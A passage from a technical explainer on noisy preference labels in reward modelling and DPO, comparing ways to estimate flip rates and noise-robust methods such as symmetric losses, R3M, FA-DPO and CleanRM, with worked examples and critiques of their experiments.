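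De Juan and colleagues instead count labels in a group of examples. They split the data in two and train a scoring function on one part. They rank the examples in the other part by score and consider groups of the top-scoring ones, down to a minimum size. They keep the group in which the largest share of labels agree, and estimate ε as the share that disagree. They prove an error bound with two terms for a group chosen in advance. The first is a sampling term, which depends on the size of the group and not on the number of dimensions. With two classes and 1,000 examples in the group, it is 0.086 at 95% confidence, although the typical sampling error would be nearer 0.01. The second is a bias from examples in the group whose true label differs from the rest.

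For preferences, this bias is unavoidable, because the Bradley-Terry model never gives a response a 100% chance of winning. Suppose people truly prefer the better response 95% of the time in the selected group, and ε = 0.2. The share of dissenting labels is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23, so the method overestimates ε by counting some real preferences as flips. De Juan and colleagues also assume that the error rate depends only on the true label. If annotators make fewer mistakes on obvious pairs, an estimate from those pairs will be too low for the rest.

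### Several labels for one pair

Another way to separate label flips from real variation in which response is better is to have several people label each pair. Suppose A always comes from a strong model and B from a weak one, and each pair has one right answer, which every annotator would choose if they made no mistakes. If A is right in 90% of pairs and ε = 0.2, each annotator picks A 74% of the time, and three annotators all pick A in 46% of pairs. If there were no flips and A were right in 74% of pairs, all three would pick A in 74% of them. If A were always right and ε were 0.26, all three would pick A in 41%. A gets 74% of the labels in every case, so one label per pair can't distinguish them, but the rate at which annotators agree can.

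*Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2023) proves that three labels per example are necessary and sufficient to identify the matrix for that example. The labels must be independent given the true label, have the same error rates, and carry some information, which for uniform flips means that ε is not one half. The result also assumes that the frequency of each pattern of labels is known, and in practice estimating these frequencies takes many similar examples.

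Three labels are needed when true As and true Bs can have different error rates. Those two rates and p make three unknowns, but two labels provide only two independent frequencies: how often both are A and how often both are B. *InstanT* (2023), a paper on learning from partly labelled data, reproduces the proof that two labels are not enough. A single flip rate leaves only two unknowns, so two labels are sufficient. By the earlier formula for disagreement, 2ε(1 − ε), a disagreement rate of 32% would mean that ε is 0.2 or 0.8. Extra labels can't rule out 0.8, so the developer still has to assume that most labels are correct. Liu and colleagues' theorem has the same ambiguity.

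A more serious problem with preference data is that the theorem assumes all three labels refer to the same true label, but two people can sincerely prefer different responses. If each annotator's true preference is a separate draw that favours A with probability p, the recorded labels are independent and each favours A 74% of the time. Three annotators then all pick A 41% of the time, whichever row of the table is correct, and no number of annotators can determine ε. A flip rate of 0.26 would also give 41%, so a developer who applied the theorem anyway would count every minority preference as a mistake.

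Asking the same person again avoids this problem if their preference stays the same and their mistakes are independent. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retest, 32% of answers changed. Under these assumptions, that would imply a flip rate ε of 20%, but sampling error alone would allow any rate from about 12% to 31%. With enough repeated labels, a developer could also estimate a separate error rate for each annotator.

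### Auditing a subset

A developer could instead have someone check a random sample of labels and count the errors. If ε is 0.2, an audit of 400 pairs would usually give an estimate within four percentage points of the true rate. CleanRM, a method for training reward models when some pairs are mislabelled more often than others, also relies on an audited subset.

The result depends on what the auditor counts as an error. In the comparison where 90% of people prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, a perfectly careful auditor who reports their own preference would contradict the recorded label 31% of the time, because some contradictions are differences of taste. The estimate would be closer to 20% if the auditor judged only clear-cut pairs, or looked for specific mistakes such as choosing a response that answers the wrong question.

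### Using the structure of the reward model

Bradley-Terry scores provide another clue, because the gaps between them have to add up. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that flips change the log-odds of a preference, and in the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds are the score gap. The gaps calculated from flipped labels therefore don't add up, as in the earlier example with recorded win rates of 74%, 74% and 79.3%. A developer can try different values of ε, undo the flips for each one, and see which value makes the gaps consistent:

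| Assumed ε | Gap A–B, and gap B–C | Sum of the two | Gap A–C from its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 2.09 | 1.34 |
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 1.86 |
| 0.2 | 2.20 | 4.39 | 4.39 |

Only ε = 0.2 works. The developer could fit ε as a parameter of the forward loss, along with the scores, instead of testing values one by one.

Most of the information about flip rates comes from pairs with large reward gaps, where uniform flips keep recorded agreement from rising above 1 − ε. Flips are harder to detect when the gaps are small. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the true gaps are 0.5 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 1 between A and C. A plain Bradley-Terry model fitted to the first two pairs predicts that A beats C in 64.4% of labels, while the actual figure is 63.9%. Detecting that difference would take roughly 100,000 labels per comparison.

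The method also attributes any other departure from the Bradley-Terry model to flips. For example, the pooled labels of people with different tastes generally don't fit one set of scores, even if nobody makes a mistake. But the uncertainty that Im and Li describe divides every gap between scores by the same number, which leaves the gaps consistent, so the method can't detect it.

### Tuning ε on validation data

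Many developers would tune ε by training with several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues chose their rate for HH-RLHF this way. They compared values by accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model scored the recorded winner higher.

The held-out labels contain flips too. If the flips are uniform, then

accuracy on recorded labels = ε + (1 − 2ε) · accuracy on true labels

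A model that is more accurate on the true labels is therefore also more accurate on the recorded ones, but at a flip rate of ε = 0.2, a two-point lead shrinks to 1.2 points. With 1,000 held-out pairs, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the flip rate that scores highest could easily do so by chance.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to ε because it depends only on which response scores higher, and with unlimited data plain DPO ranks the responses correctly without any correction. The ε with the best accuracy is probably the one that most helps training on a finite dataset, so the 0.1 for HH-RLHF shouldn't be read as a measurement of its flip rate.

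Choosing the flip rate by loss on held-out labels instead of accuracy doesn't help. The ordinary loss is lowest for a model that predicts the recorded 74%, so it selects ε = 0, or no correction. If the developer scores each candidate with its own backward loss, the lowest achievable value falls from 0.57 at ε = 0 to 0.33 at 0.2 and zero at 0.26. Above 0.26 it has no lower limit, so this method would always select the largest rate tried. The forward loss can't distinguish between the combinations in the opening table, because they all predict the same recorded labels.

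Clean held-out labels would solve the problem, because the ordinary loss on them would be lowest at p = 0.9 and choosing the flip rate with the lowest loss would give the correct one. But a developer who has checked those labels could estimate the rate directly by counting how many were wrong.

### The cost of a wrong rate

Let q be the recorded probability that A wins and ε̂ the rate that the developer assumes. With unlimited data, backward correction aims at

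(q − ε̂) / (1 − 2ε̂)

This equals the true probability if ε̂ is correct. For q = 0.74 and a true rate of 0.2, the targets are:

| Assumed rate | Target probability | Target score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 0.26 | 1.00 | infinite |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | none |

If the developer assumes 0.1, the correction is incomplete but still better than none. If they assume 0.3, the target is 1.1, which no probability can reach. The average loss is then −1.1 · log p + 0.1 · log(1 − p), which has no minimum. Once A's score is well above B's, each further unit of gap lowers the loss by about 0.1, so training keeps widening the gap until the developer stops it or the scores reach some limit. Unlike the earlier problem with the backward loss, which arose when a network memorised individual labels, this one occurs even with unlimited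 data.

Overestimating the flip rate is therefore the worse error, especially for pairs with a clear favorite. If people prefer A 99% of the time and ε is 0.2, then q = 0.794, and an assumed rate of 0.21 is too high. A dataset with many easy pairs leaves almost no room to overestimate, so a developer using backward correction would do better to choose a value at the low end of the plausible range.

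Forward correction has the same target as long as that target is between 0 and 1. If the assumed rate is high enough to put the target outside that range, forward correction also makes the gap as large as possible, as in the earlier example with a = 0.8. But its loss is bounded and its gradient shrinks as the gap grows, so an overestimate does less damage to training.

### Symmetric losses

Some losses need no flip rate. Let z be the score gap in favour of the recorded winner and ℓ(z) the loss. The loss is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant K:

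ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

Now let z be the gap in favour of the true winner. A flip, which happens with probability ε, changes the loss from ℓ(z) to ℓ(−z), which equals K − ℓ(z). The average loss is

(1 − ε) · ℓ(z) + ε · (K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(z) + εK

With a symmetric loss, flips therefore multiply the average clean loss by a positive number and add a constant. This doesn't change how models rank by average loss, so the best model on clean labels is also the best on flipped ones, even if no available model fits the preferences exactly. Backward correction has the same advantage, and applying it to a symmetric loss would change only the scale and the constant.

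The simplest symmetric loss is the sigmoid loss, which is the probability that the model gives to the response labeled as the loser. If the model gives the true winner 90%, the loss is 0.1 on a correct label and 0.9 on a flipped one, which add up to 1. If 20% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.2), the average loss is 0.26, or 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2. The ordinary logistic loss isn't symmetric, because the sum of its two values grows with the gap between the model's scores for the two responses.

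Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use these losses to train language models in a method called SymPO. They also want to cover asymmetric noise, where the error rate depends on which response is better. For example, annotators who favour whichever response appears on the left will miss more winners on the right. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so swapping the responses and reversing the label leaves it unchanged. Nishimori and colleagues imagine doing this to a random half of the pairs. Left and right winners would then be equally common and have the same error rate, which is the average of the original two rates, weighted by how often each side truly wins. If the left response is better 80% of the time, and annotators never miss a winner on the left but miss half of those on the right,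 the combined error rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

This argument has a gap, because the proof finds only the average error rate, while the derivation above needs every pair to have the same rate. This holds if the responses were shown in random order, since each was then equally likely to benefit from the bias. The conclusion doesn't follow if the bias depends on the responses themselves. An earlier version of the paper, *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), gives the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's. Swapping positions doesn't change which model wrote which answer, so the labels are still correct where GPT-4 did better and wrong everywhere else. No loss could recover the true preferences from those labels alone, and the example also violates the theorem's condition that both error rates are below one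 half.

### What symmetric losses give up

A symmetric loss can recover which response is better, but not by how much. If 55% of the recorded labels favour A, the average sigmoid loss is

0.55 · (1 − p) + 0.45 · p = 0.55 − 0.10p

This is lowest at p = 1, so a slight preference and an overwhelming one both lead to an unlimited gap. In practice, the gap's size depends on when training stops and what the model learns from other pairs.

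Nishimori and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank all responses correctly. They prove that a language model trained on such a reward model will earn a higher average true reward than the starting model, but the improvement may be tiny. For example, if the starting model gives A and B equal probability and the correct scores would raise A to 90%, a reward model with the right ranking but a gap of only 0.01 could raise A to just 50.2%. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also assumes unlimited data and an error rate that doesn't vary with the content of the pair.

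Their first experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, with the larger digit as the better "response" and labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model. They trained on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes. Without added flips, the model trained with the logistic loss picked the larger digit 89.8% of the time, and the one trained with the sigmoid loss 91.2%. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy fell to 58.3% and 68.8%. The logistic loss would also find the right winner with unlimited data, so the difference probably comes from memorisation. The sigmoid loss changes the score gap between two responses in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the recorded winner. Like the forward loss, it therefore has little effect on a pair when p is near 0.

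The language model tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a single pass over 20,000 pairs from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini judged the results against reference answers. The ramp loss in the table is another symmetric loss, flat at both ends with a straight downward slope between them.

| Loss | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
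|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss beat DPO in every column. At least half of its advantage at 40% flips was present without added flips, so robustness to the added noise can't explain all of it. Robustness to errors in the original labels may explain some of the rest. The 2026 version claims only "competitive or higher performance than existing robust methods in high-noise scenarios".

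The rDPO row is surprising because the method did no better than DPO, even though the team gave it the exact rate of added flips. In the *Unbiased Alignment* experiments, backward correction raised DPO's average win rate by about 9 to 13 points. The difference may come from a mistake in the 2025 paper, whose appendix gives an rDPO formula that adds the loss on the reversed label instead of subtracting it, which would turn rDPO into a rescaled version of cDPO. But this could be a misprint, since the appendix also swaps the two weights in cDPO, and a model trained on that cDPO formula would have learned to prefer the worse responses. Until someone checks the code, these results are weak evidence against backward correction.

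### Distributionally robust DPO

Distributionally robust methods allow for some difference between the training data and the data the developer would have wanted, without modeling how errors arise. The developer sets how large a difference to allow for. Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, in effect weights each pair by p^(1/β′), where p is the model's probability for the recorded winner and β′ is a constant. At β′ = 1, a pair with p = 0.1 gets a ninth of the weight of a pair with p = 0.9, and the best model over the whole dataset is the same as for the sigmoid loss. With a very large β′, the method reduces to plain DPO. DPO-PRO, a later variant, allows only the preference probabilities to differ, not the prompts or responses, and this penalizes confident predictions where the preference signal is weak. Neither method requires a flip rate, but the developer still has to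 choose the constant, and tuning it on noisy labels raises the same difficulties as tuning ε. The methods also protect against differences in general and aren't designed to recover the solution that clean labels would have given. Dr. DPO reduces the weight of any pair whose recorded winner has a low probability under the model, including correctly labeled pairs that the model hasn't yet learned.

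## What if some pairs are mislabelled more often than others?

Most of the corrections described so far use one flip rate for the whole dataset. Annotators probably make fewer mistakes when one response is gibberish than when both are long and technical, so the true rate differs between pairs. Suppose it is 5% for the easy half of the pairs and 35% for the hard half, and people truly prefer A 90% of the time in all of them. The labels then favour A 86% of the time on the easy pairs and 62% on the hard ones. Backward correction with the correct average rate, ε = 0.2, overcorrects the easy pairs to an impossible 110% and undercorrects the hard ones to 70%.

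Varying rates can also change which response comes out on top, even if every rate is below one half. Suppose A is a long technical answer that annotators often misjudge, so 40% of labels are wrong whenever A is in the pair, while B and C are short and nobody makes mistakes about them. With 100 labels for each comparison, the results are:

| Comparison | True preference for the first | Flip rate | Recorded wins |
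|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 0.4 | 54 to 46 |
| A against C | 95% | 0.4 | 59 to 41 |
| B against C | 90% | 0 | 90 to 10 |

A is the best response, but it has 113 recorded wins and B has 136. When every comparison has the same number of labels, a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their total wins, so it ranks B first. Backward correction with a single rate multiplies each of the three results' distance from 50–50 by the same factor, so B stays ahead.

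A strong bias can push the flip rate above one half on some pairs. If ε is 0.6 and people truly prefer A 90% of the time, the labels favour A only 42% of the time. Correcting with an assumed flip rate of 0.2 then lowers the figure to 37%, even further from the true 90%.

Giving every pair its own flip rate would solve these problems in principle, but most datasets have only one label per pair. The model could then fit any label by treating it as a flip, which makes the identifiability problem worse. Each method below therefore restricts the rates by assuming that errors are rare, predicting the rates from a few features, or using an audited subset.

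### R3M: an offset for each pair

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, gave each pair an offset δ inside the Bradley-Terry formula and called the method R3M:

P(recorded label) = σ( gap + δ )

The gap is the score of the recorded winner minus the score of the recorded loser. An offset of zero gives the ordinary model, and a large positive offset accounts for a label that contradicts the scores. If offsets were free, they could account for every label and the scores would learn nothing. R3M therefore charges for them:

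loss = −log σ( gap + δ ) + λ · |δ|

A penalty on absolute size tends to make most offsets exactly zero, as in the lasso, a standard method for selecting a few variables out of many. The training alternates. With the scores fixed, the best offset for each pair is

δ = max( log(1/λ − 1) − gap, 0 )

The reward model takes an ordinary training step with the offsets held fixed. The formula takes almost no compute, and the method also works for DPO.

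R3M gives a pair an offset only if the model assigns its recorded label a probability below 1 − λ. In the date-ideas pair, the recorded winner scores 2 lower than the other response. With λ = 0.3, the offset is 2.85, which raises the predicted probability of the label from 12% to 70% and reduces the push towards the wrong response from 0.88 to 0.3. In general, the push from each pair is 1 − p, as in plain training, but capped at λ. Forward correction goes further, because its push fades towards zero as the model becomes more confident that a label is wrong.

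For language models, Bukharin and colleagues tried λ values of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. These caps are mild, since a λ of 0.75 would lower the push from the date-ideas pair only from 0.88 to 0.75.

### Do errors become rarer as datasets grow?

The theory behind R3M assumes that the number of corrupted labels, s, grows more slowly than the number of pairs, n. Its error bound for the rewards contains the term 4s/n, which approaches zero as the dataset grows only if the share of corrupted labels also approaches zero. For example, if errors grew with the square root of the number of pairs, a project with 1,000 errors in its first 10,000 pairs would have 10,000 errors in a million, and its error rate would fall from 10% to 1%.

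Nothing in the measurements described earlier suggests that the flip rate falls as a dataset grows. People changed 32% of their answers after three days, and unanimous crowd workers and unanimous experts chose opposite winners on 9.2% of items. Neither figure is a flip rate, but both come from how people judge each item, and a larger dataset would contain more such judgements. In the Cleanlab counts, the two largest datasets had the highest shares of flagged items, which is the opposite of what the assumption requires, although a flag doesn't prove an error. If the flip rate stays constant, even at a low value, the term 4s/n doesn't approach zero as the dataset grows.

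Bukharin and colleagues report that R3M gave nonzero offsets to 1.2% of pairs in a dialogue dataset (HH-RLHF) and 10.8% in a summarisation dataset. These shares depend on λ, which sets how strongly the model's prediction must contradict the label before a pair gets an offset. They measure human error no better than Cleanlab's flags do, though Claude 3 agreed with the labels less often on the pairs with offsets.

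The guarantee also doesn't show that the offsets help. It sets the penalty to 1/n in a loss averaged over n pairs, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formulas above. At that value the cap on the push has no effect and every fitted offset is zero, so the guarantee applies to ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which tolerates a small number of errors anyway.

The experiments are more encouraging. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots from comparisons generated with the true reward. They corrupted the labels by making choices more random, by giving too much weight to recent events, or by reversing the clearest comparisons. R3M beat the ordinary loss in 26 of 27 settings, often with noise that was far from sparse. For example, at a middle level of randomness, R3M raised the Ant robot's return from 67% to 85% of what the true reward achieves. However, results varied widely between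 runs, and R3M had a tuning advantage because the team could choose among nine values of λ.

On Llama-2-7B with the original human labels, R3M raised DPO's win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summarisation. Claude 3 Sonnet judged responses to 800 prompts per task. A filtering baseline, which dropped pairs with a small learned reward difference and retrained, scored 55.1% on dialogue, well below R3M, and 62.6% on summarisation, slightly above it. The gains over DPO are useful evidence because the experiment added no artificial label flips, but limiting how strongly each pair can affect training could also help for reasons unrelated to wrong labels.

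### FA-DPO: predicting the rate from features

If annotators err more on certain kinds of pairs, a model might learn which kinds. FA-DPO, the version of forward correction that Xu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, predicts each pair's flip rate with a logistic regression:

ε(pair) = σ( w · h + b )

Here h is a list of six features, and w and b are weights to be learned. Two features are the average length of the responses and the difference between their lengths, since long texts are tiring to compare. Two more are the average and difference of the responses' log-probabilities under the language model. Log-probability is closely related to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model, and these features are included on the reasoning that unpredictable text is harder for people to read. The last two use the DPO scores, whose difference is the reward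 margin, which is small when the choice between responses is close.

All six features stay the same if the two responses swap places. This keeps the predicted rate from depending on which response won, but it also limits the errors the method can describe. Suppose annotators are always right when the longer response is better, and wrong 40% of the time when the shorter one is. FA-DPO can use the size of the length difference but not which response is longer, so it has only one rate for both cases. If the two cases are equally common, that rate would be about 20%, which is too high where the longer response is better and too low where the shorter one is. So FA-DPO can't properly represent a preference for long answers.

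A higher flip rate makes the recorded label more probable, and so lowers the loss, when the language model gives the recorded winner less than a 50% chance, but it raises the loss when that chance is above 50%. Over many pairs, the predictor therefore learns to assign high flip rates to the kinds of pairs where the language model's predictions often disagree with the labels.

Training alternates between batches that update this predictor and batches that update the language model. It begins with a warm-up using the plain DPO loss, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. The warm-up is also necessary because every DPO gap starts at zero, so the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. Flipping labels doesn't change a 50% prediction, so the predictor would have nothing to learn from. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy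 was between 77% and 85% without the warm-up and between 97% and 99% with it.

### The gradient below, at and above one half

The push towards the recorded winner has the same formula as before, with the pair's own ε. It depends on the predicted flip rate as follows:

| Model's probability for the recorded winner | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
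| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0 | −0.21 |

If the estimated probability that a label is wrong is below one half, the model still trains towards the recorded label, but less strongly than under plain DPO. At exactly one half, the label carries no information and the pair has no effect on training, as if the developer had filtered it out. Above one half, the model trains towards the recorded loser, which amounts to relabelling the pair. FA-DPO therefore applies by degrees the filtering and relabelling that a developer would do when cleaning a dataset, and it can revise these adjustments during training.

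The reversal also creates a risk when the predictor wrongly estimates a flip rate above one half for a group of pairs, because the language model then starts to learn the reversed preference. As it does, it contradicts those labels more strongly, which seems to confirm the high rate. The loss doesn't show the mistake, because a reversed preference with a high enough flip rate predicts the same labels as the true preference with the true flip rate. The outcome therefore depends on the warm-up and on what the model learns from other pairs.

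The earlier proof that the forward loss leads to the clean solution assumes that every predicted flip rate is correct. Xu and colleagues also prove that if the language model's preference probabilities are already correct, gradient descent quickly finds the right weights for the flip-rate predictor. This result also requires varied features and no pairs on which people are evenly split. Each guarantee assumes that the other component is already accurate, but in practice both start out wrong. Alternating between them may well improve both, but the theorems don't show that it will.

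### What the FA-DPO experiments tested

Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback and measured how often its DPO score was higher for the better response in clean test pairs. The table also includes ROPO, another noise-tolerant loss.

| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.22% | 61.77% | 58.63% | 51.87% |
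| cDPO | 67.20% | 62.57% | 59.00% | 53.93% |
| rDPO | 70.13% | 65.90% | 61.70% | 47.67% |
| ROPO | 70.75% | 64.93% | 58.93% | 54.07% |
| FA-DPO | 73.05% | 67.20% | 69.77% | 70.77% |

At 40% flips, FA-DPO scored almost 17 points higher than the next best method, and rDPO did worse than guessing. Larger models gave similar results. Llama-3.1-8B scored 78.87% with FA-DPO at 40% flips and 66.59% with ROPO, and the gap was about as large on Mistral-7B. On HH_Golden, a version of the HH-RLHF dialogues in which the chosen responses are much better than the rejected ones, FA-DPO reached 98.83% at 40% flips and no other method exceeded 62%.

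Oddly, FA-DPO's accuracy in the table rises from 67.20% to 70.77% as the share of flipped labels increases from 10% to 40%. The way the team flipped the labels probably explains this. They used a logistic model, built on the same kinds of features as FA-DPO's predictor, to compute a flip probability for every pair, and reversed every label whose probability was above 0.8. They adjusted the model until the desired share of pairs crossed that threshold. After that, no randomness was involved in which labels were reversed. A rule like that is easy to learn, and a larger share of reversed pairs gives the predictor more examples of it.

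The same rule is close to the worst case for the competing methods. A method with one flip rate assumes that, when 40% of labels are flipped, each label has a 40% chance of being wrong. Here, every label in some regions of the data was wrong, and more random sampling would not have revealed the right ones. FA-DPO could predict a flip rate near 100% in those regions and reverse the labels. Xu and colleagues made the task harder in these runs by giving the predictor only the length features, while the flips could depend on all six features. The near-complete recovery suggests that length was enough to locate most of the flipped pairs.

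Differences in the quality of the generated text were much smaller. With 40% of UltraFeedback's preference labels flipped, Pythia's win rate against its starting model was 69.8% with FA-DPO, 67.3% with ROPO and 64.4% with plain DPO. Plain DPO's scores were barely better than chance at recognising good responses, yet the model still wrote better responses than it did before training. The gaps were larger on Llama-3.1-8B, where FA-DPO's win rate was 68.5% and the next-best methods' was 56.1%.

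When no flips were added, FA-DPO used all six features on the full training set and reached 73.05% accuracy, compared with 70.75% for ROPO. The test set had only about 1,400 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points. The error of the difference is probably smaller because all methods were tested on the same pairs. FA-DPO's win rate was 66.85%, no better than DPO's 67.00%. A language model wrote UltraFeedback's labels, so this comparison provides little evidence about human mistakes.

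### Noise made to suit the method

To test a method, researchers need to know which labels are wrong, so they usually treat a dataset's labels as correct and flip some by a rule. If the rule resembles the method's own noise model, a good result shows that the method can correct the kind of errors it assumes. This check is necessary, but it doesn't show that people make errors of that kind.

How well rDPO works seems to depend heavily on the rule that determines which labels are wrong. In the 2024 film-review test, every label had the same 40% chance of being flipped, and rDPO matched training on clean labels. In the FA-DPO tests, 40% of labels were again wrong, but a rule based on content chose them, and rDPO did worse than plain DPO. The models and measures also differ, but the change of rule is the obvious explanation. FA-DPO is also vulnerable to a change of rule. If human errors depend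 on fatigue, missing expertise or a liking for flattery, a predictor based on length and perplexity may miss them.

A fairer test would use several kinds of noise, including some that break the method's assumptions. R3M's robot experiments did this, and their results with dense noise are stronger evidence for the method than its theory is. An even better test would train on ordinary annotators' labels and evaluate on labels that other people have checked carefully. Runs without added flips are a partial substitute, because any errors in their labels weren't designed to suit a particular method. In those runs, R3M gained about four points in win rate on human-labelled data, while FA-DPO gained nothing on UltraFeedback and 0.35 points over the best rival on HH_Golden.

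### CleanRM: learning the rates from checked labels

The most recent method uses an audited subset to locate the errors. In the October preprint *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on single responses, each rated good (1) or bad (0). They argue that users of real products click or press "like" far more readily than they compare two answers. CleanRM estimates two flip rates for every response: μ, the chance that annotators record a good response as bad, and ν, the chance that they record a bad one as good.

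Given these rates, the method converts each recorded label r into an estimate of the true one:

recovered label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3. A recorded 1 becomes 1.17 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.5. If the response is truly good, the average is 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and if it is truly bad, the average is 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0. The recovered labels are therefore correct on average if μ and ν are accurate.

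CleanRM finds the rates by comparing the recovered labels with the audited ones using optimal transport, a method for matching one distribution to another with the smallest total mismatch. Here it matches responses in the noisy data to audited responses. The mismatch between two responses is the difference between their labels plus the distance between their texts, as measured by a language model's internal representations. Without the text distance, the method could match a recovered label for a cooking question to an audited label for a medical one. A small neural network predicts μ and ν for every response, and training adjusts it to lower the total mismatch. CleanRM then puts the learned rates into the two-rate version of backward correction and trains the reward model.

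Pan and colleagues prove that the estimated rates approach the true ones under certain conditions, but their proof averages the recovered label over the possible flips, while the procedure has only one recorded label for each response. A label recovered from a single record is always at least 1 or at most 0. If the label cost were a plain squared difference, setting both rates to zero would therefore minimize the cost of every possible match, and the method would find no noise. The team rescales the costs within each batch, which changes this calculation, so the method's success may depend more on such details than on the theorem.

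### CleanRM's results

The experiments used HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. The team converted their scores into good-or-bad labels, kept 5% of the training data as the audited subset, and corrupted the labels in the rest. A reward model trained on the clean labels determined how likely each response's label was to be flipped. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

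| Training | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Backward correction, one global rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Forward correction, two rates per response | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| CleanRM (backward, two rates per response) | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Individual rates account for most of the improvement over a single global rate, which is direct evidence that a single rate loses much of the benefit of correction when errors depend on content. Backward correction also beats forward correction on all three datasets, whereas *Unbiased Alignment* reports the opposite. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the bias of the forward loss. A more likely reason is that they trained a small network on top of an existing reward model and stopped early. Backward correction has stronger theoretical support for models too simple to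 fit the true probabilities, and early stopping gives the network less time to memorise labels.

The audited subset can apparently be quite small. On UltraFeedback with a 20% flip rate, R² stayed above 0.47 when the team used only a fifth of the subset, about 1% of the training data. The better reward models also led to safer assistants. After the team trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, an AI judge rated 66.5% of its responses to HarmBench's adversarial prompts as safe with the uncorrected reward model, 74.9% with TrainRef, the strongest rival, and 79.4% with CleanRM.

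CleanRM has the best R² and squared error on every dataset, but not the best mean absolute error. On HelpSteer its absolute error is 0.163, and ten of the 20 rival methods have lower errors, the lowest being 0.076. This is less damaging than it sounds, because a model can have a low absolute error on HelpSteer without learning anything about the responses. The reported R² and squared error together imply that about nine in ten test labels belong to one class, so a model that always predicted that class would have an absolute error of only 0.10. Absolute error rewards predictions close to 0 or 1, whereas squared error rewards accurate probabilities, which are more useful in a reward model.

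The larger limitation is again the simulated noise. The flip probabilities came from a reward model's predictions, so similar responses probably had similar rates, which suits a method that learns from nearby audited examples. The audited labels were also correct by construction, while a real auditor would make some mistakes and have their own tastes. CleanRM also doesn't work on preference pairs yet, and Pan and colleagues leave that extension to future work. It could be valuable because, if the developer always listed the longer response first, two rates per pair could describe a bias towards length, which FA-DPO's single rate can't.

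### Correcting and selecting methods compared

Pan and colleagues sorted the rival methods by whether they use clean labels and whether they have a statistical guarantee. Most methods with a guarantee use a noise model to correct the loss. The others, which the paper calls heuristic, include methods that select or reweight examples and some robust losses. The table gives the range of R² within each group.

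| Group | Methods | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting, no clean labels | 6 | −0.100 to 0.258 | 0.403 to 0.443 | 0.684 to 0.757 |
| Heuristic, no clean labels | 6 | 0.006 to 0.286 | 0.407 to 0.458 | 0.685 to 0.769 |
| Correcting, with clean labels | 3 | 0.076 to 0.119 | 0.422 to 0.437 | 0.702 to 0.733 |
| Heuristic, with clean labels | 5 | 0.062 to 0.291 | 0.423 to 0.470 | 0.716 to 0.771 |

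The best heuristic method beats the best older correction on every dataset, whether or not the correction uses clean labels. But the two groups' ranges overlap heavily, and CleanRM, also a correction, beats them all. On HelpSteer, all three older corrections that used clean labels did worse than the best four that didn't, so clean labels didn't guarantee a better result. Pan and colleagues note that earlier methods generally assume one noise rate for all examples, and an audit can't help much if the developer uses it only to estimate an average noise rate.

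The heuristic group is too mixed to show how filtering alone performs. Among its methods that use no clean labels, SelectiveRM, the team's own earlier method, scored highest. Co-teaching, in which two networks each select low-loss examples for the other to learn from, is much closer to plain filtering. It scored 0.006 on HelpSteer, and on all three datasets it ranked below five of the six corrections that worked without clean labels.

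## What if some annotators are less reliable than others?

R3M, FA-DPO and CleanRM use the content of a pair to look for labelling errors. Knowing who labelled the pair can also help. If one annotator often contradicts colleagues who otherwise agree with each other, that annotator's labels deserve less weight. If the dataset records who labelled each pair, a developer can estimate how much weight to give each annotator's labels.

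### The Dawid-Skene method

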